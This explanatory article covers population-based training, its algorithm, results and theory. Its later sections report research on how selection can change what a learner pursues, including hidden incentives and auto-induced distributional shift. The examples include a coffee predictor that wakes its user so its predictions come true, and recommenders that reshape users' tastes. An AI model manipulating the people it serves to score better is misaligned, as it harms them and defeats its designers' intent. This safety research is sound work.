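# Population-based training as meta-learning, and how selection can change what a learner pursues

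## What is population-based training, and which objectives does it involve?

Population-based training (PBT) is a method for training several neural networks side by side on the same task. At intervals, a simple rule replaces the networks that are doing badly with copies of those doing well, and randomly changes some of the copies' training settings. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind introduced the method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) as a way to tune those settings automatically, which is still its main use.

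Besides tuning hyperparameters, population-based training selects among networks, because it copies whole networks according to a score. This selection favours whatever made the winners score well, including things that nobody meant to reward. There is a small body of AI safety research on whether this can change what a network's behaviour is directed at, as well as how quickly the network learns. The answer depends on details of the algorithm, and finding it requires distinguishing several things that are all called "the objective".

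### Networks, losses and settings

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights a little at a time to improve some measured quantity. When a network learns from examples with known answers, that quantity is usually a loss, a number that grows with the size of the errors. In reinforcement learning there are no known answers. The network, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a game or a simulated robot body, and training tries to increase the reward that the environment returns. One run through the task is an episode, and the agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Both kinds of training usually use gradient descent, which computes how a small change to each weight would affect the loss or the expected reward, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that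 helps.

Training by gradient descent requires someone to choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step), the penalty on large weights, or the extra reward an agent gets for varied behaviour. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) describes this choice as a nested problem, because evaluating a setting requires running the training, which is itself an optimisation.

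Franceschi and colleagues show why gradient descent can't pick the hyperparameters along with the weights. Their example is a text classifier in which one hyperparameter sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Minimising the training loss over both the weights and this hyperparameter sets the penalty to its lowest allowed strength whatever the data, because a weaker penalty always makes the total loss smaller. But the penalty is there to stop the classifier from fitting quirks of its training examples. Checking whether it is set well requires a measurement outside the training loss, typically the error on a validation set, which consists of examples kept out of training. So even ordinary tuning involves two objectives, one for training the weights and another for evaluating the result.

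Grid search, the simplest method, tries every combination of values from a short list for each hyperparameter, so the number of training runs grows exponentially with the number of hyperparameters. Random search instead draws combinations from chosen ranges, and works much better when only a few hyperparameters matter. Franceschi and colleagues calculate that if three hyperparameters matter and half the range of each is good, 23 draws give a 95% chance of at least one good combination, however many irrelevant hyperparameters there are. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial, balancing regions that look good against regions where the model's predictions are uncertain. It needs fewer trials, but they run largely one after another, and each may take days.

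In their usual form, all these methods choose one configuration and keep it for the whole run. This is a limitation because a learning rate that suits an untrained network may be much too high for a nearly finished one. In reinforcement learning, the problem itself also changes during training, because what an agent can learn from depends on which parts of the environment it can already reach. A brute-force search over whole schedules is infeasible because the number of possible schedules grows exponentially with the number of steps. PBT instead searches for a schedule during a single round of training.

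### The algorithm

A PBT population consists of learners. Each learner is a set of weights, θ, together with its own hyperparameters, h, which at the start usually come at random from chosen ranges. Every learner then cycles through five operations, to which Jaderberg and colleagues gave these names:

1. *Step* updates the weights once by gradient descent, under the learner's current hyperparameters. In symbols, θ ← step(θ | h).
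2. *Eval* measures how well the learner is doing at present and records the result as a single number.
3. *Ready* checks whether the learner has trained for long enough since its last change for a comparison to be informative.
4. *Exploit* compares the learner with others in the population and, if it is doing badly enough, replaces its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better learner.
5. *Explore* follows only if *exploit* has made a replacement. It alters the newly copied hyperparameters at random, and gradient descent carries on from the copied weights.

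The repeated gradient steps form an inner loop, and *exploit* and *explore* form a slower outer loop around it. The interval, T, is the number of inner steps between two outer steps. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) applies the terms "inner loop" and "outer loop" to PBT, borrowing them from research on meta-learning, which uses machine learning to produce or adjust learning algorithms. The interval varies a lot with the task. In the 2017 experiments, it was 2,000 gradient steps for a translation network and between one and ten million steps of play for game agents.

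Two rules for *exploit* appear in most of that work. Under truncation selection, the outer loop ranks the whole population, and each learner in the bottom 20% copies a randomly chosen member of the top 20%. With 40 learners, each of the lowest eight takes the weights and hyperparameters of one of the highest eight, while the 24 in between keep their own and continue training. Under t-test selection, a learner picks another at random and compares their rewards from the last ten episodes. It copies the other only if the other's average is higher and the gap is too large to attribute to chance under Welch's t-test, a standard statistical check. Truncation always replaces some learners, even when the gaps in the ranking are mostly noise, whereas t-test selection can leave all of them in place.

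*Explore* usually multiplies each copied hyperparameter by either 0.8 or 1.2, chosen independently at random, so a learning rate of 0.001 becomes 0.0008 or 0.0012. A variant sometimes draws a new value from the original range instead. A single change of that size has little effect, but five increases in a row multiply a setting by about 2.5. If learners with these increases keep being selected, the population drifts toward higher values, which produces a schedule that nobody specified.

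Each learner writes its score and a saved copy of itself to shared storage and reads the others' entries when its turn comes, so population-based training needs no central controller. The procedure takes about as long as one ordinary training run but uses many machines at once. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) classifies population-based training as a bilevel optimisation method, in which short gradient-based updates solve an inner problem while an outer mechanism selects and adapts the settings.

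The score from *eval* can be any number, such as games won, tasks completed, or a rating from another program, because *exploit* needs only a ranking. Gradient descent, by contrast, can only improve a quantity whose slope it can compute. The score also doesn't have to be the quantity that *step* improves. Jaderberg and colleagues note only that the two should be correlated.

### A worked example

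The 2017 paper illustrates the method on a problem small enough to do by hand. A "network" has just two weights, *a* and *b*, and its true score is

Q = 1.2 − (a² + b²).

The best possible score is 1.2, with both weights at zero. The difficulty is that no learner can follow the slope of Q. Each one can follow only a surrogate,

Q̂ = 1.2 − (h₀a² + h₁b²),

in which the coefficients h₀ and h₁ play the part of hyperparameters. Q stands for what one cares about, such as performance on new data, and Q̂ for what one can train on. There are two learners, both starting from (0.9, 0.9), where the true score is 1.2 − 1.62 = −0.42. Learner A has coefficients (1, 0) and learner B has (0, 1).

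When A trains alone, its surrogate does not depend on *b*, so the slope in that direction is zero and gradient descent leaves *b* at 0.9 while *a* shrinks towards zero. The true score rises at every step but can never exceed 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39, which is the plateau near 0.4 in the paper. B stalls at the same score with the two weights exchanged. More training does not help either of them, because each has almost maximised its own surrogate.

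The weaker learner now copies the other's position every four steps but keeps its own coefficients. With a step size of 0.05, each step multiplies the weight a learner is shrinking by 0.9. After four steps, A is at about (0.59, 0.90) and B is at about (0.90, 0.59). Both score 0.04, and we break the tie by having B copy A. B then continues shrinking *b* from A's position, and four steps later it is at about (0.59, 0.59) with a score of 0.50, already above the plateau. A now has the lower score, so it copies B and resumes shrinking *a*.

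| Gradient steps | Either learner without copying | A with copying | B with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.42 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Limit | 0.39 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

These figures leave out *explore*. The paper's own runs perturb the coefficients slightly after each copy, but there too most of the improvement comes from copying, and perturbation adds a little. Copying helps in this case because the two learners have complementary defects, and it lets each work on what the other has neglected.

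The result is different in full PBT, where the weaker learner copies the coefficients as well. Ray, an open-source framework for running machine-learning jobs in parallel, has PBT built in, and its tutorial *Visualizing Population Based Training (PBT) Hyperparameter Optimization* logs a run of almost the same problem. The true score there has a factor of ¾ on a², which removes the tie. After four steps the scores are 0.244 and 0.064. The weaker learner copies the stronger, including its coefficients of (0, 1), so its surrogate does not depend on *a*. *Explore* then multiplies the zero coefficient by 1.2, which leaves it at zero. Four steps later the same learner is behind again and copies again, but this time *explore* happens to draw new coefficients of roughly 0.92 and 0.63, so the learner can now shrink both weights. By the next comparison it leads by 0.683 to 0.528 and the other learner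 copies it. After 100 steps both score above 1.1999.

Copying passes on a learner's limitations along with its progress, and whether the population overcomes them depends on what variation remains in it. A lucky draw comes quickly in a problem with two weights, but that isn't guaranteed in a large network, where a copy might inherit far more than two coefficients.

### Results in 2017, and uses since

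The original experiments compared PBT with random search using the same number of learners. On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game environments, the best agent averaged 93% of human performance with random search and 106% with PBT, using a population of 40. On four Atari games, PBT with a population of 80 raised the average from 147% to 181%. The gain in StarCraft II mini-games was smaller, from 36% to 39%.

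For English-to-German translation, PBT was compared with a baseline that engineers had already tuned heavily. PBT selected directly on BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's translation overlaps with a human one, and scored 22.65 on the test set, compared with 22.30 for the baseline. The gain was modest, but PBT also found on its own a learning-rate schedule resembling the hand-made one. The rate started small, jumped by three orders of magnitude and then decayed slowly.

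Since then, PBT has been used mostly in reinforcement learning, where results are very sensitive to hyperparameters and vary widely between runs. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) call it a popular choice among practitioners there in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, which tries to correct its tendency to favour quick gains. In robotics, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ADEPT*, used a population of 16 to train policies for robot arms with many-fingered hands, in simulation, for transfer to real machines. Every 200 million simulated frames, ADEPT compares the policies, and the bottom 40% become candidates for change. Candidates close to the best policy only have their hyperparameters altered, while those far behind also receive new weights. For one of the two robots, the population accumulated about 228 years of simulated experience in roughly 100 hours.

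Researchers have more recently applied PBT to language models. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* that PBT has rarely been used in post-training, the stage at which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. They used it for reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's answers. On a collection of logic puzzles, eight learners trained with PBT reached an average test accuracy of 77.6%, compared with 75.4% for eight independent runs with the same computing budget. When both groups started with deliberately poor hyperparameters, the PBT population ended at 76.4% and the independent runs at 40.9%.

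The second comparison is much more impressive, and it fits the method's strengths. With well-chosen settings, the run that did best on validation data reached 78.0% on the test without any copying, almost the same as PBT's 78.1%. Copying mainly improved the weaker runs. With bad settings, none of the independent runs was good, and copying and perturbation together kept the population from collapsing.

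### Three things that get called the objective

The toy problem has two functions that could reasonably count as the objective. Real uses of PBT add something else that is not in the code.

The *selection score*, or fitness, is the number that *eval* returns and the outer loop uses to rank learners. In the toy problem it is Q. The *training objective* is the loss or reward that the inner loop improves, in this case Q̂. The two often differ for mundane reasons. BLEU has no usable gradient, so a translation network trains on an ordinary prediction loss, and the outer loop uses BLEU only to rank learners. In robotics, engineers commonly train on a shaped reward, which gives partial credit for steps towards success. Lee and colleagues do so, but they rank policies by success rate because the size of the shaped reward changes with the altered hyperparameters and with the difficulty of each policy's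 task. A ranking by shaped reward would partly reflect those differences rather than how well the policies perform.

The *pursued objective* is the outcome that a learner's behaviour promotes, judged by what the learner gives up to get it. For example, an agent in a maze might earn points for collecting apples and, during training, a small bonus for entering rooms it has not seen before. As long as the apples are in unseen rooms, we can't tell from its behaviour which of the two it is pursuing. We can test this by putting the apples in a familiar room and leaving an unseen room empty. If the agent passes up the apples and enters the empty room, it is pursuing new rooms in this sense, and the number of apples it gives up gives some idea of how strongly.

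This claim is only about behaviour. It does not imply that the network represents "new room" or that it wants anything. Reading the training objective in the code also does not show what the agent will pursue. The code might give apples ten times the weight of novelty, and the agent might still head for the empty room because apples and novelty always occurred together during training and nothing corrected the habit.

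In PBT, designers normally choose the selection score once and the outer loop applies it throughout, but the training objective can change during the run. In the 2017 Atari experiments, the hyperparameters that PBT could perturb included the weight on an intrinsic reward, which one part of the agent's network earned for moving in directions set by another part. PBT ranked agents by the game's own reward throughout, but each act of copying could raise or lower the intrinsic reward's weight by a fifth. As a result, two members of the population were generally training on different mixtures of the two rewards at any given moment. Xu and colleagues go further and let the outer loop switch a learner between two loss functions, both of which stayed in use to the end of their puzzle run.

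The objective a learner pursues can change even when its training objective does not. The simplified version of PBT that *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) uses as a comparison method shows how. Its eight learners all keep the same constant hyperparameters, and the outer loop only copies weights from the best fifth to the worst fifth every ten updates. If two of these learners had come to behave differently under the same reward, copying one's weights to the other would replace the other's behaviour without a gradient step or a change to any reward function.

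The selection score is fixed, with a small qualification. Lee and colleagues rank each policy by its success at its own current level of difficulty, so the rule is constant but two policies may face different tasks. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, the outer loop may also change how randomly a model samples its answers during evaluation, which can shift a learner's score without changing its weights. A selection score is also only a proxy for what the designers want. When Jaderberg and colleagues applied PBT to image generators, they planned to report a standard automatic rating of image quality, so they selected on a variant computed with a different classifier to avoid fitting the population to the rating they would publish.

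A rising selection score is therefore weak evidence of what a learner is pursuing, because many different aims can produce the same score on the tasks the outer loop uses to measure it. Better evidence comes from cases where a learner repeatedly passes up reward that it could have earned under its training objective.

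## In what sense is it meta-learning, and what does it optimise?

Researchers often describe meta-learning as learning to learn. An inner algorithm solves a task, such as classifying images, and an outer algorithm uses the results to change how the inner one learns. The survey *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) adds that this change should improve an outer objective, such as accuracy on new data or speed of learning. The learning procedure improves with more attempts at learning, just as predictions improve with more examples in ordinary learning.

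Most work on meta-learning is multi-task. The outer loop trains on many related tasks to produce a procedure that copes well with tasks outside that set. MAML, for example, finds starting weights from which a few gradient steps are enough to learn a new task. PBT is single-task meta-learning, in which all the inner learning concerns one task and the aim is to do better on it. It is also what Hospedales and colleagues call online, meaning that the settings and the weights change together within one run.

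Whether PBT counts as meta-learning depends on the definition. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* calls it a meta-learning algorithm without qualification. The 2020 survey leaves out random search and Bayesian optimisation because researchers rarely count them as meta-learning, but it includes a DeepMind project that used population-based reinforcement learning to train agents to play a Capture the Flag game. An older definition by the computer scientist Sebastian Thrun would exclude PBT because it requires performance to improve with the number of tasks, and PBT normally trains on only one.

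A PBT run leaves a trained network and a record of the settings that helped the networks in that particular population, whereas a multi-task meta-learning method leaves a learning procedure that someone can reuse. To test how much the settings helped by themselves, Jaderberg and colleagues compared full PBT on DeepMind Lab with training that used the hyperparameters PBT had reached by the end of a run. Full PBT did better. The outer loop had mostly learned which settings to use at each stage, given the networks it had at the time.

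### The two-level problem

Let F(θ, h) be the selection score of a learner with weights θ and hyperparameters h, and let L(θ, h) be its training objective, written as a loss. The textbook version of the problem has two levels:

choose h to maximise F(θ\*(h), h),

where θ\*(h) is the θ that minimises L(θ, h).

The lower line describes the inner loop, which finds the best weights for a given h. The upper line describes the outer loop, which compares values of h by the score of the weights each one produces. Training depends on h but cannot change it. For the text classifier with an adjustable penalty, h is the strength of the penalty, L is the penalised training loss and F is accuracy on the validation set.

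Jaderberg and colleagues state the same problem for whole schedules. Their h is a sequence (h₁, h₂, …, h_K) with one entry per gradient step, and the score is eval(optimise(θ | h)), the model's evaluation after all K steps. In their translation experiment, K was 400,000. Comparing schedules exactly would take a full training run for each, so they present PBT as a fast approximation.

The approximation changes the problem because PBT scores weights long before training has finished, and its outer loop overwrites weights as well as choosing hyperparameters. Suppose two learners have the same hyperparameters but different weights because they started from different random values. They count as a single candidate in the two-level problem, where only h distinguishes candidates, but PBT's outer loop can compare them and copy one learner's weights over the other's.

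### What the outer loop can reach

According to *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, PBT's outer loop has unusual control over the result because it selects weights directly and acts many times in one run.

Direct selection matters because a method such as Bayesian optimisation can influence weights only through the settings. If no learning rate reliably produces a certain behaviour, a search over learning rates cannot favour it. PBT can spread the behaviour if just one learner has it, for whatever reason, and scores well. Gradient descent and random starting values produce varied weights, and the outer loop selects among them. Jaderberg and colleagues compare the method to Lamarckian evolutionary algorithms, named after the biologist who held that offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life. A copied learner likewise inherits all of its source's training.

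This division of labour also explains how selection can work on networks with millions of weights. Hospedales and colleagues note that purely evolutionary methods need populations that grow rapidly with the number of values being evolved, and generally fit large models less well than gradient methods do. PBT perturbs only a few hyperparameters and leaves fine adjustment of the weights to gradient descent.

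Repetition lets small advantages build up. The translation experiment had an interval of 2,000 steps, so each learner had about 200 opportunities to copy another. The image generators trained for a million steps with an interval of 5,000, which also gives 200 opportunities. If an advantage multiplied a behaviour's odds in the population by 1.02 at every outer step, 200 steps would multiply them by about 52. In a population of 32 or 45, chance would often outweigh an advantage that small, but behaviours with larger advantages would have time to take over.

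Jaderberg and colleagues tested selection on weights and selection on hyperparameters separately in an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. They used populations of 20 learners on four DeepMind Lab levels. In one version, learners copied and perturbed hyperparameters but kept their own weights. In another, learners copied weights but kept their original hyperparameters.

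| Level | Random search | Hyperparameters only | Weights only | Full PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-match memory task | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| Water maze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Horseshoe arena | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
| Maze with random goal | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |

Full PBT, which copies both weights and hyperparameters, beat random search on all four levels, by 22% on average. Copying only hyperparameters did 23% worse than random search. Copying only weights beat random search on two levels and lost on the other two, so its overall result depends on the averaging method. It did about 5% better if one averages the percentage differences, but slightly worse if one averages the raw scores. The paper describes copying weights alone as somewhat beneficial and copying both as clearly best. The comparison covers only four levels and has no error bars, so it can't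 support much more than that.

Copying hyperparameters alone may have worked poorly because settings that suit a network at one stage of training can be bad at another. When a learner that has fallen behind copies a low learning rate from a more advanced one, it gets the setting without the progress that made it appropriate. Copying the weights too keeps the hyperparameters matched to the network's stage of training.

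### A theory for slow selection

In *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (March 2026), the mathematicians Giacomo Borghi, Hyesung Im and Lorenzo Pareschi work out what the outer loop maximises when training is much faster than selection. Their model treats each learner as a point (θ, h) that moves in two ways.

Between outer steps, the weights follow noisy gradient descent in continuous time:

dθ = −∇L(θ, h) dt + √(2/β) dB.

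The first term moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. The second adds noise to represent the randomness of training on small batches of data, and a larger β means less noise. In this simplest form of the model, the noise is equally strong in every direction.

The outer loop replaces each learner, on average once per unit of time, with a copy of one drawn from the population. It picks learner *j* as the source with probability proportional to exp(F_j), so a learner whose F is one point higher is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked. The copy keeps the source's weights, but its hyperparameters shift by a small random amount, h′ = h_j + σξ, where ξ is normally distributed with mean zero and σ sets the size of the mutations. This rule is gentler than truncation selection because it discards good learners as readily as bad ones. The paper sketches how to adapt the equations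 to ranking rules and leaves the proofs for later work.

They then take two limits. With infinitely many learners, the random events average out and the population becomes a smooth density that evolves predictably. With infinitely fast training, the weights forget where they started before the next outer step and settle into an equilibrium that depends only on h:

μ(θ | h) ∝ exp(−β L(θ, h)).

Weights with low loss are the most probable, and more so when the noise is small. Since h alone now determines how the weights are distributed, selection effectively acts on hyperparameters, and it favours them according to what the paper calls the effective fitness:

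F̄(h) = log ∫ exp(F(θ, h)) μ(θ | h) dθ.

In words, one would train with h many times, take the exponential of each final score, average the exponentials, and take the logarithm. The resulting value is never below the plain average score, and it tends to favour settings whose scores vary.

The paper's test problem is simple enough to evaluate the integral. The score is 1.2 − (a² + b²), as in the two-weight example from 2017, but the loss pulls both weights towards a value h₀ instead of towards zero, and a second hyperparameter h₁ sets the strength of the noise. At equilibrium each weight has a normal distribution with mean h₀ and variance h₁²/4, and the effective fitness works out as

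F̄ = 1.2 − ln(1 + h₁²/2) − 2h₀² / (1 + h₁²/2).

Effective fitness measures two different faults, bias and noise, on one scale. It equals 1.2, the best possible value, when both hyperparameters are zero. A bias of h₀ = 0.5 without noise lowers it to 0.70, and noise of h₁ = 1 without bias lowers it to 0.79.

When selection is weak and mutations are small, the density ρ(h) of hyperparameters in the population follows the replicator-mutator equation, which biologists use for populations under selection and mutation:

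∂ρ/∂t = ρ (F̄(h) − ⟨F̄⟩) + (σ²/2) Δρ.

Here ⟨F̄⟩ is the population's average effective fitness. The first term increases the share of settings whose effective fitness is above average and reduces the share of those below it. The second term describes how mutation spreads the population out, where Δ is the Laplacian, as in the heat equation.

As the training noise shrinks, F̄(h) approaches the objective of the two-level problem, F(θ\*(h), h), which is the score of the fully trained weights. The error is at most a constant times 1/√β. The proof assumes, among other things, that the loss has a single well-behaved minimum for every h. So when selection is slow and training is nearly noiseless, PBT optimises the score of the weights that each setting would eventually produce.

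The paper also proves that the population's mean hyperparameter, m(t), approaches the best setting, h\*. For any chosen tolerance,

|m(t) − h\*|² ≤ e^(−t) |m(0) − h\*|² + (1 − e^(−t)) × tolerance/2,

up to a fixed time horizon. If the squared distance starts at 1 and the tolerance is 0.01, the mean is within tolerance after about 5.3 units of time, or roughly five replacements per learner. The theorem's main assumptions are:

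- The effective fitness is continuous and has exactly one global maximum.
- It falls off roughly quadratically far from the maximum, and it falls fast enough near the maximum to make the best setting identifiable.
- The starting population has some density around h\*.
- The selection pressure, a factor that multiplies the effective fitness, is large enough. How large depends on the fitness function, the starting population and the time horizon.

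These are strong conditions. Real hyperparameters can have several good regions, and nobody knows the required selection pressure in advance. The result also concerns only the mean, while mutation keeps individual learners scattered around it. In addition, the paper's two main theorems make incompatible assumptions. The theorem that justifies replacing a finite population with a smooth density assumes a bounded score. The convergence theorem assumes an effective fitness that falls without limit as h moves away from the best setting, which is impossible with a bounded score. The two theorems therefore cannot yet be combined to guarantee convergence for a finite population.

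The bigger difficulty is that PBT with short intervals breaks the assumption about time scales. An interval in the translation experiment was 0.5% of the run, which is very unlikely to be long enough for a large network's weights to stop depending on their starting point. The 2017 ablation also suggests that the assumption fails, because PBT on hyperparameters alone did far worse than the full method, which copies weights too. If weights reached an equilibrium set by h before every outer step, copying them would make no difference, and the two versions would do equally well.

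In the paper's simulations of the two-weight problem, with 100,000 learners, the distribution of hyperparameters came closer to the theoretical limit as the interval grew from 20 to 50 to 100 training steps. The paper also describes training 500 networks to balance a pole on a moving cart. The equilibrium could not be sampled in this task, so the effective fitness was approximated by averaging each network's score over several recent episodes. The population improved faster with longer averages, which suggests that a score from a single moment is a poor guide to how good a hyperparameter setting is.

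With short intervals, the outer loop selects combinations of weights and settings by their current scores. The weights depend on their lineage's history, so the theory no longer gives a function of h alone that the process maximises. Selection and training can also have opposite effects on the score. In one simulation with 50 training steps between outer steps, the median score jumped whenever learners copied one another, then declined until the next copying because training moved the weights towards targets that mutation had displaced. Tracking such a population requires a way to add up the effects of selection and training that does not depend on their relative speed.

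### Accounting for drift in any trait

In evolutionary biology, the Price equation splits any change in a population into natural selection and environmental change, according to *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022). George Price published the equation in 1970. Steven Frank's *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies it to learning algorithms as well as to organisms.

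Let z be any trait that one can measure as a number in every learner. It could be a learning rate, or the share of episodes in which an agent in a maze heads for a room it has not seen. Let w be a learner's relative fitness, meaning the number of learners in the next round that come from it, counting itself if it survives. Because the population size is fixed, w averages 1. If Δz is the change in the trait between a learner and its successors, then the mean trait changes by

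Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

Suppose a fraction qᵢ of the population has trait zᵢ. After copying, the fraction is qᵢwᵢ, and after further training the trait is zᵢ + Δzᵢ. The change in the mean is Σ qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σ qᵢzᵢ, which rearranges into Σ qᵢ(wᵢ − 1)zᵢ plus Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ. The first sum is the covariance of fitness and trait. It measures selection, and is positive when learners with more of the trait leave more copies. The second sum is the average change between parent and offspring, which *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) calls transmission bias. In PBT, it covers every change to a trait apart from copying, including gradient descent and the random perturbation of hyperparameters.

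Suppose there are 100 maze agents. Half head for unseen rooms in 80% of episodes and have a relative fitness of 1.2. The other half do so in 20% of episodes and have a relative fitness of 0.8. The mean rate is 0.5. After copying, there are 60 agents of the first kind and 40 of the second, so selection raises the mean by 0.06, to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. If the training objective slightly discourages visits to unseen rooms, and training lowers that rate by 0.02 in every agent, the mean ends at 0.54, a net change of +0.04. The habit has become more common in the population even though gradient descent weakened it in each agent.

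Under truncation selection, learners in the bottom fifth leave no successors, those in the middle leave one each, and those in the top fifth leave two on average. The first term, the expected contribution of selection, is therefore one fifth of the gap between the top group's mean trait and the bottom group's. If the top fifth head for unseen rooms in 70% of episodes and the bottom fifth in 40%, selection adds 0.06 on average to the population mean in one outer step. Anyone who can measure the trait could calculate this during a run.

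Frank also rewrites the covariance as the slope of fitness on the trait multiplied by the trait's variance. In the example, the variance is 0.09 and the slope is two thirds. If the slope stayed the same while copying made the agents more alike, selection would exactly offset training when the variance fell to 0.03, and below that training would have the larger effect. Selection can push a trait against the training objective only while something keeps producing differences between learners.

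The replicator-mutator equation fits into the same scheme. In it, the mean of the hyperparameter h changes at a rate equal to the covariance of h with effective fitness, and mutation does not shift the mean because its average is zero. The Price equation also covers traits of the weights, and it does not assume equilibrium, an infinite population or a separation of time scales.

The Price equation is that general because it is only what Frank describes as a notational partition of change. It applies after the fact, to the copies that learners actually left, and it doesn't explain why a trait and fitness went together. The covariance would be the same whether heading for unseen rooms earned the agents points or the agents that did it were better at something unrelated.

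### Does selection favour good learners?

If selection reliably increased a learner's ability to improve, PBT would count as learning to learn in a stronger sense than tuning settings. Kevin Frans and Olaf Witkowski (2021) argue in *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective* that evolution can increase this ability without an explicit outer loop.

Meta-learning aims at high performance after a period of learning. In an evolving population, learning consists of mutation and selection, so the corresponding measure is how fit a genome's descendants are after some generations. Frans points out that a gene lasts only if it keeps benefiting those that inherit it. Suppose a red genome is fitter than a blue one, but half of red's offspring have lethal mutations. If only the fittest genome survives each generation, red wins every time. If many lineages survive together, red's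 losses add up and blue's descendants take over. In such a population, selection on present fitness therefore favours genomes that produce fit descendants.

In the simplest experiment, each genome has two numbers, X and R. X is its fitness, and R controls how much its offspring's X varies, with no effect on its own fitness. With 1,000 offspring per generation and many surviving lineages, R rose steadily and X improved at an increasing rate. When only the best genome survived each generation, R showed no trend. X was higher at first in this single-survivor version, but the version with many lineages overtook it.

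In another experiment, genomes occupied a grid where only certain squares had any fitness, and their values changed every ten generations. Each genome carried 16 numbers that set how far away its offspring landed. The population evolved to leave most offspring in place and send others 9 or 10 units away, which matched the distance to the neighbouring squares. When the values of the squares never changed, evolution reduced mutation as far as it could. Those genomes got stuck when the researchers moved them to a new grid where good squares were rare.

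The last test, a simulated robot arm with a goal that moved every 50 generations, had more mixed results. After 50 generations on an unfamiliar goal, the evolved population had an average fitness of −2.97, where zero is perfect, compared with −9.98 for a population that started from scratch. But the best genome in the population that started from scratch scored −2.24, better than the evolved population's best of −2.96. Evolution had made the offspring more dependable, and this apparently prevented the population from reaching the best solution.

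These experiments support the claim under fairly specific conditions: a large population, several surviving lineages, and a task that keeps changing. PBT meets these conditions only in part. Its populations usually number in the tens, and the selection score is normally fixed, though in reinforcement learning the situations an agent faces change as it improves. The experiments also used no gradient descent, and Frans did not test PBT. Evolution mostly changed how genomes mutate, whereas in standard PBT the designers fix the perturbation factors at 0.8 and 1.2, so learners can't inherit different ones.

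Something similar could still happen through what PBT learners do inherit. Their learning rates affect how fast their successors improve, and their weights may too, since some networks are easier to train further than others. But a lineage with such an advantage has to survive until the advantage shows in its score. Under truncation selection, a learner in the bottom fifth when scores are compared loses its weights, regardless of what they would have led to later.

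## Can selection make a short-sighted learner act for the future?

Selection on present scores can favour a delayed benefit if the benefit arrives before the next comparison. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike tested this with learners whose training counted only the present step. They built two very small problems in which a learner can accept a worse result now to get a better one at the next step, and compared ordinary training with PBT. The work first appeared in 2019 as a workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, with Shane Legg as a fourth author, and then in fuller form as the 2020 preprint *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*.

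### Learners that change their own inputs

Supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers) normally assumes that the examples come from a fixed source that the learner's predictions don't affect. That assumption often fails in practice. For example, a news recommender influences what its users want to read and which of them come back.

*Auto-induced distributional shift* happens when a learner's outputs change its future inputs. If a crash-prediction program is trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads, its inputs shift, but the program didn't cause the snow. If the program warns drivers and they brake in time, the resulting fall in crashes is auto-induced. Preventing crashes is the program's purpose, so these shifts aren't bad in themselves.

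Problems arise when a learner scores better by making its task easier in a way the designers did not intend. A 2019 Talks.cam announcement for a Cambridge reading group on the workshop paper gives the example of a program that predicts when someone wants coffee. The person has coffee in the morning, so the program learns to make its predictions come true by waking them when they try to sleep in.

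The 2020 paper calls an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training experience, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually performs the behaviour.

For example, a classifier would score better on a test if its weights fitted the test's answers, so an incentive to fit them is present. Researchers keep the test data out of training, which hides the incentive. Feeding test results back into training would reveal it, although a network too small to memorise the answers might still not pursue it.

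An incentive is present or absent because of the task and the score, but whether it is revealed also depends on the training method, so a designer can reveal an incentive without changing the score. A learner's failure to pursue an incentive is weak evidence that the incentive is hidden, because the learner may have lacked capacity, data or luck. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike therefore made their problems extremely simple, so that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive that its training revealed. They call the problems unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on single components of a program.

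Hiding a learner's incentive to do something does not prevent the learner from doing it. A recommender with no revealed incentive to change its users' tastes may still change them by accident, and it has no incentive to preserve them either. The paper argues that designers should often want a recommender with neither incentive, since people's tastes also change for good reasons, such as hearing a sound argument.

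### Why a designer might want myopia

In reinforcement learning, an agent normally learns to maximise the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the present reward, r₁ is the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0, only the present reward counts, and the agent is a myopic learner. Changing the future inputs can only improve future performance, so a myopic learner has no incentive to do it. This would be convenient for designers, who couldn't hope to list every undesirable way of influencing the world and attach a penalty to each.

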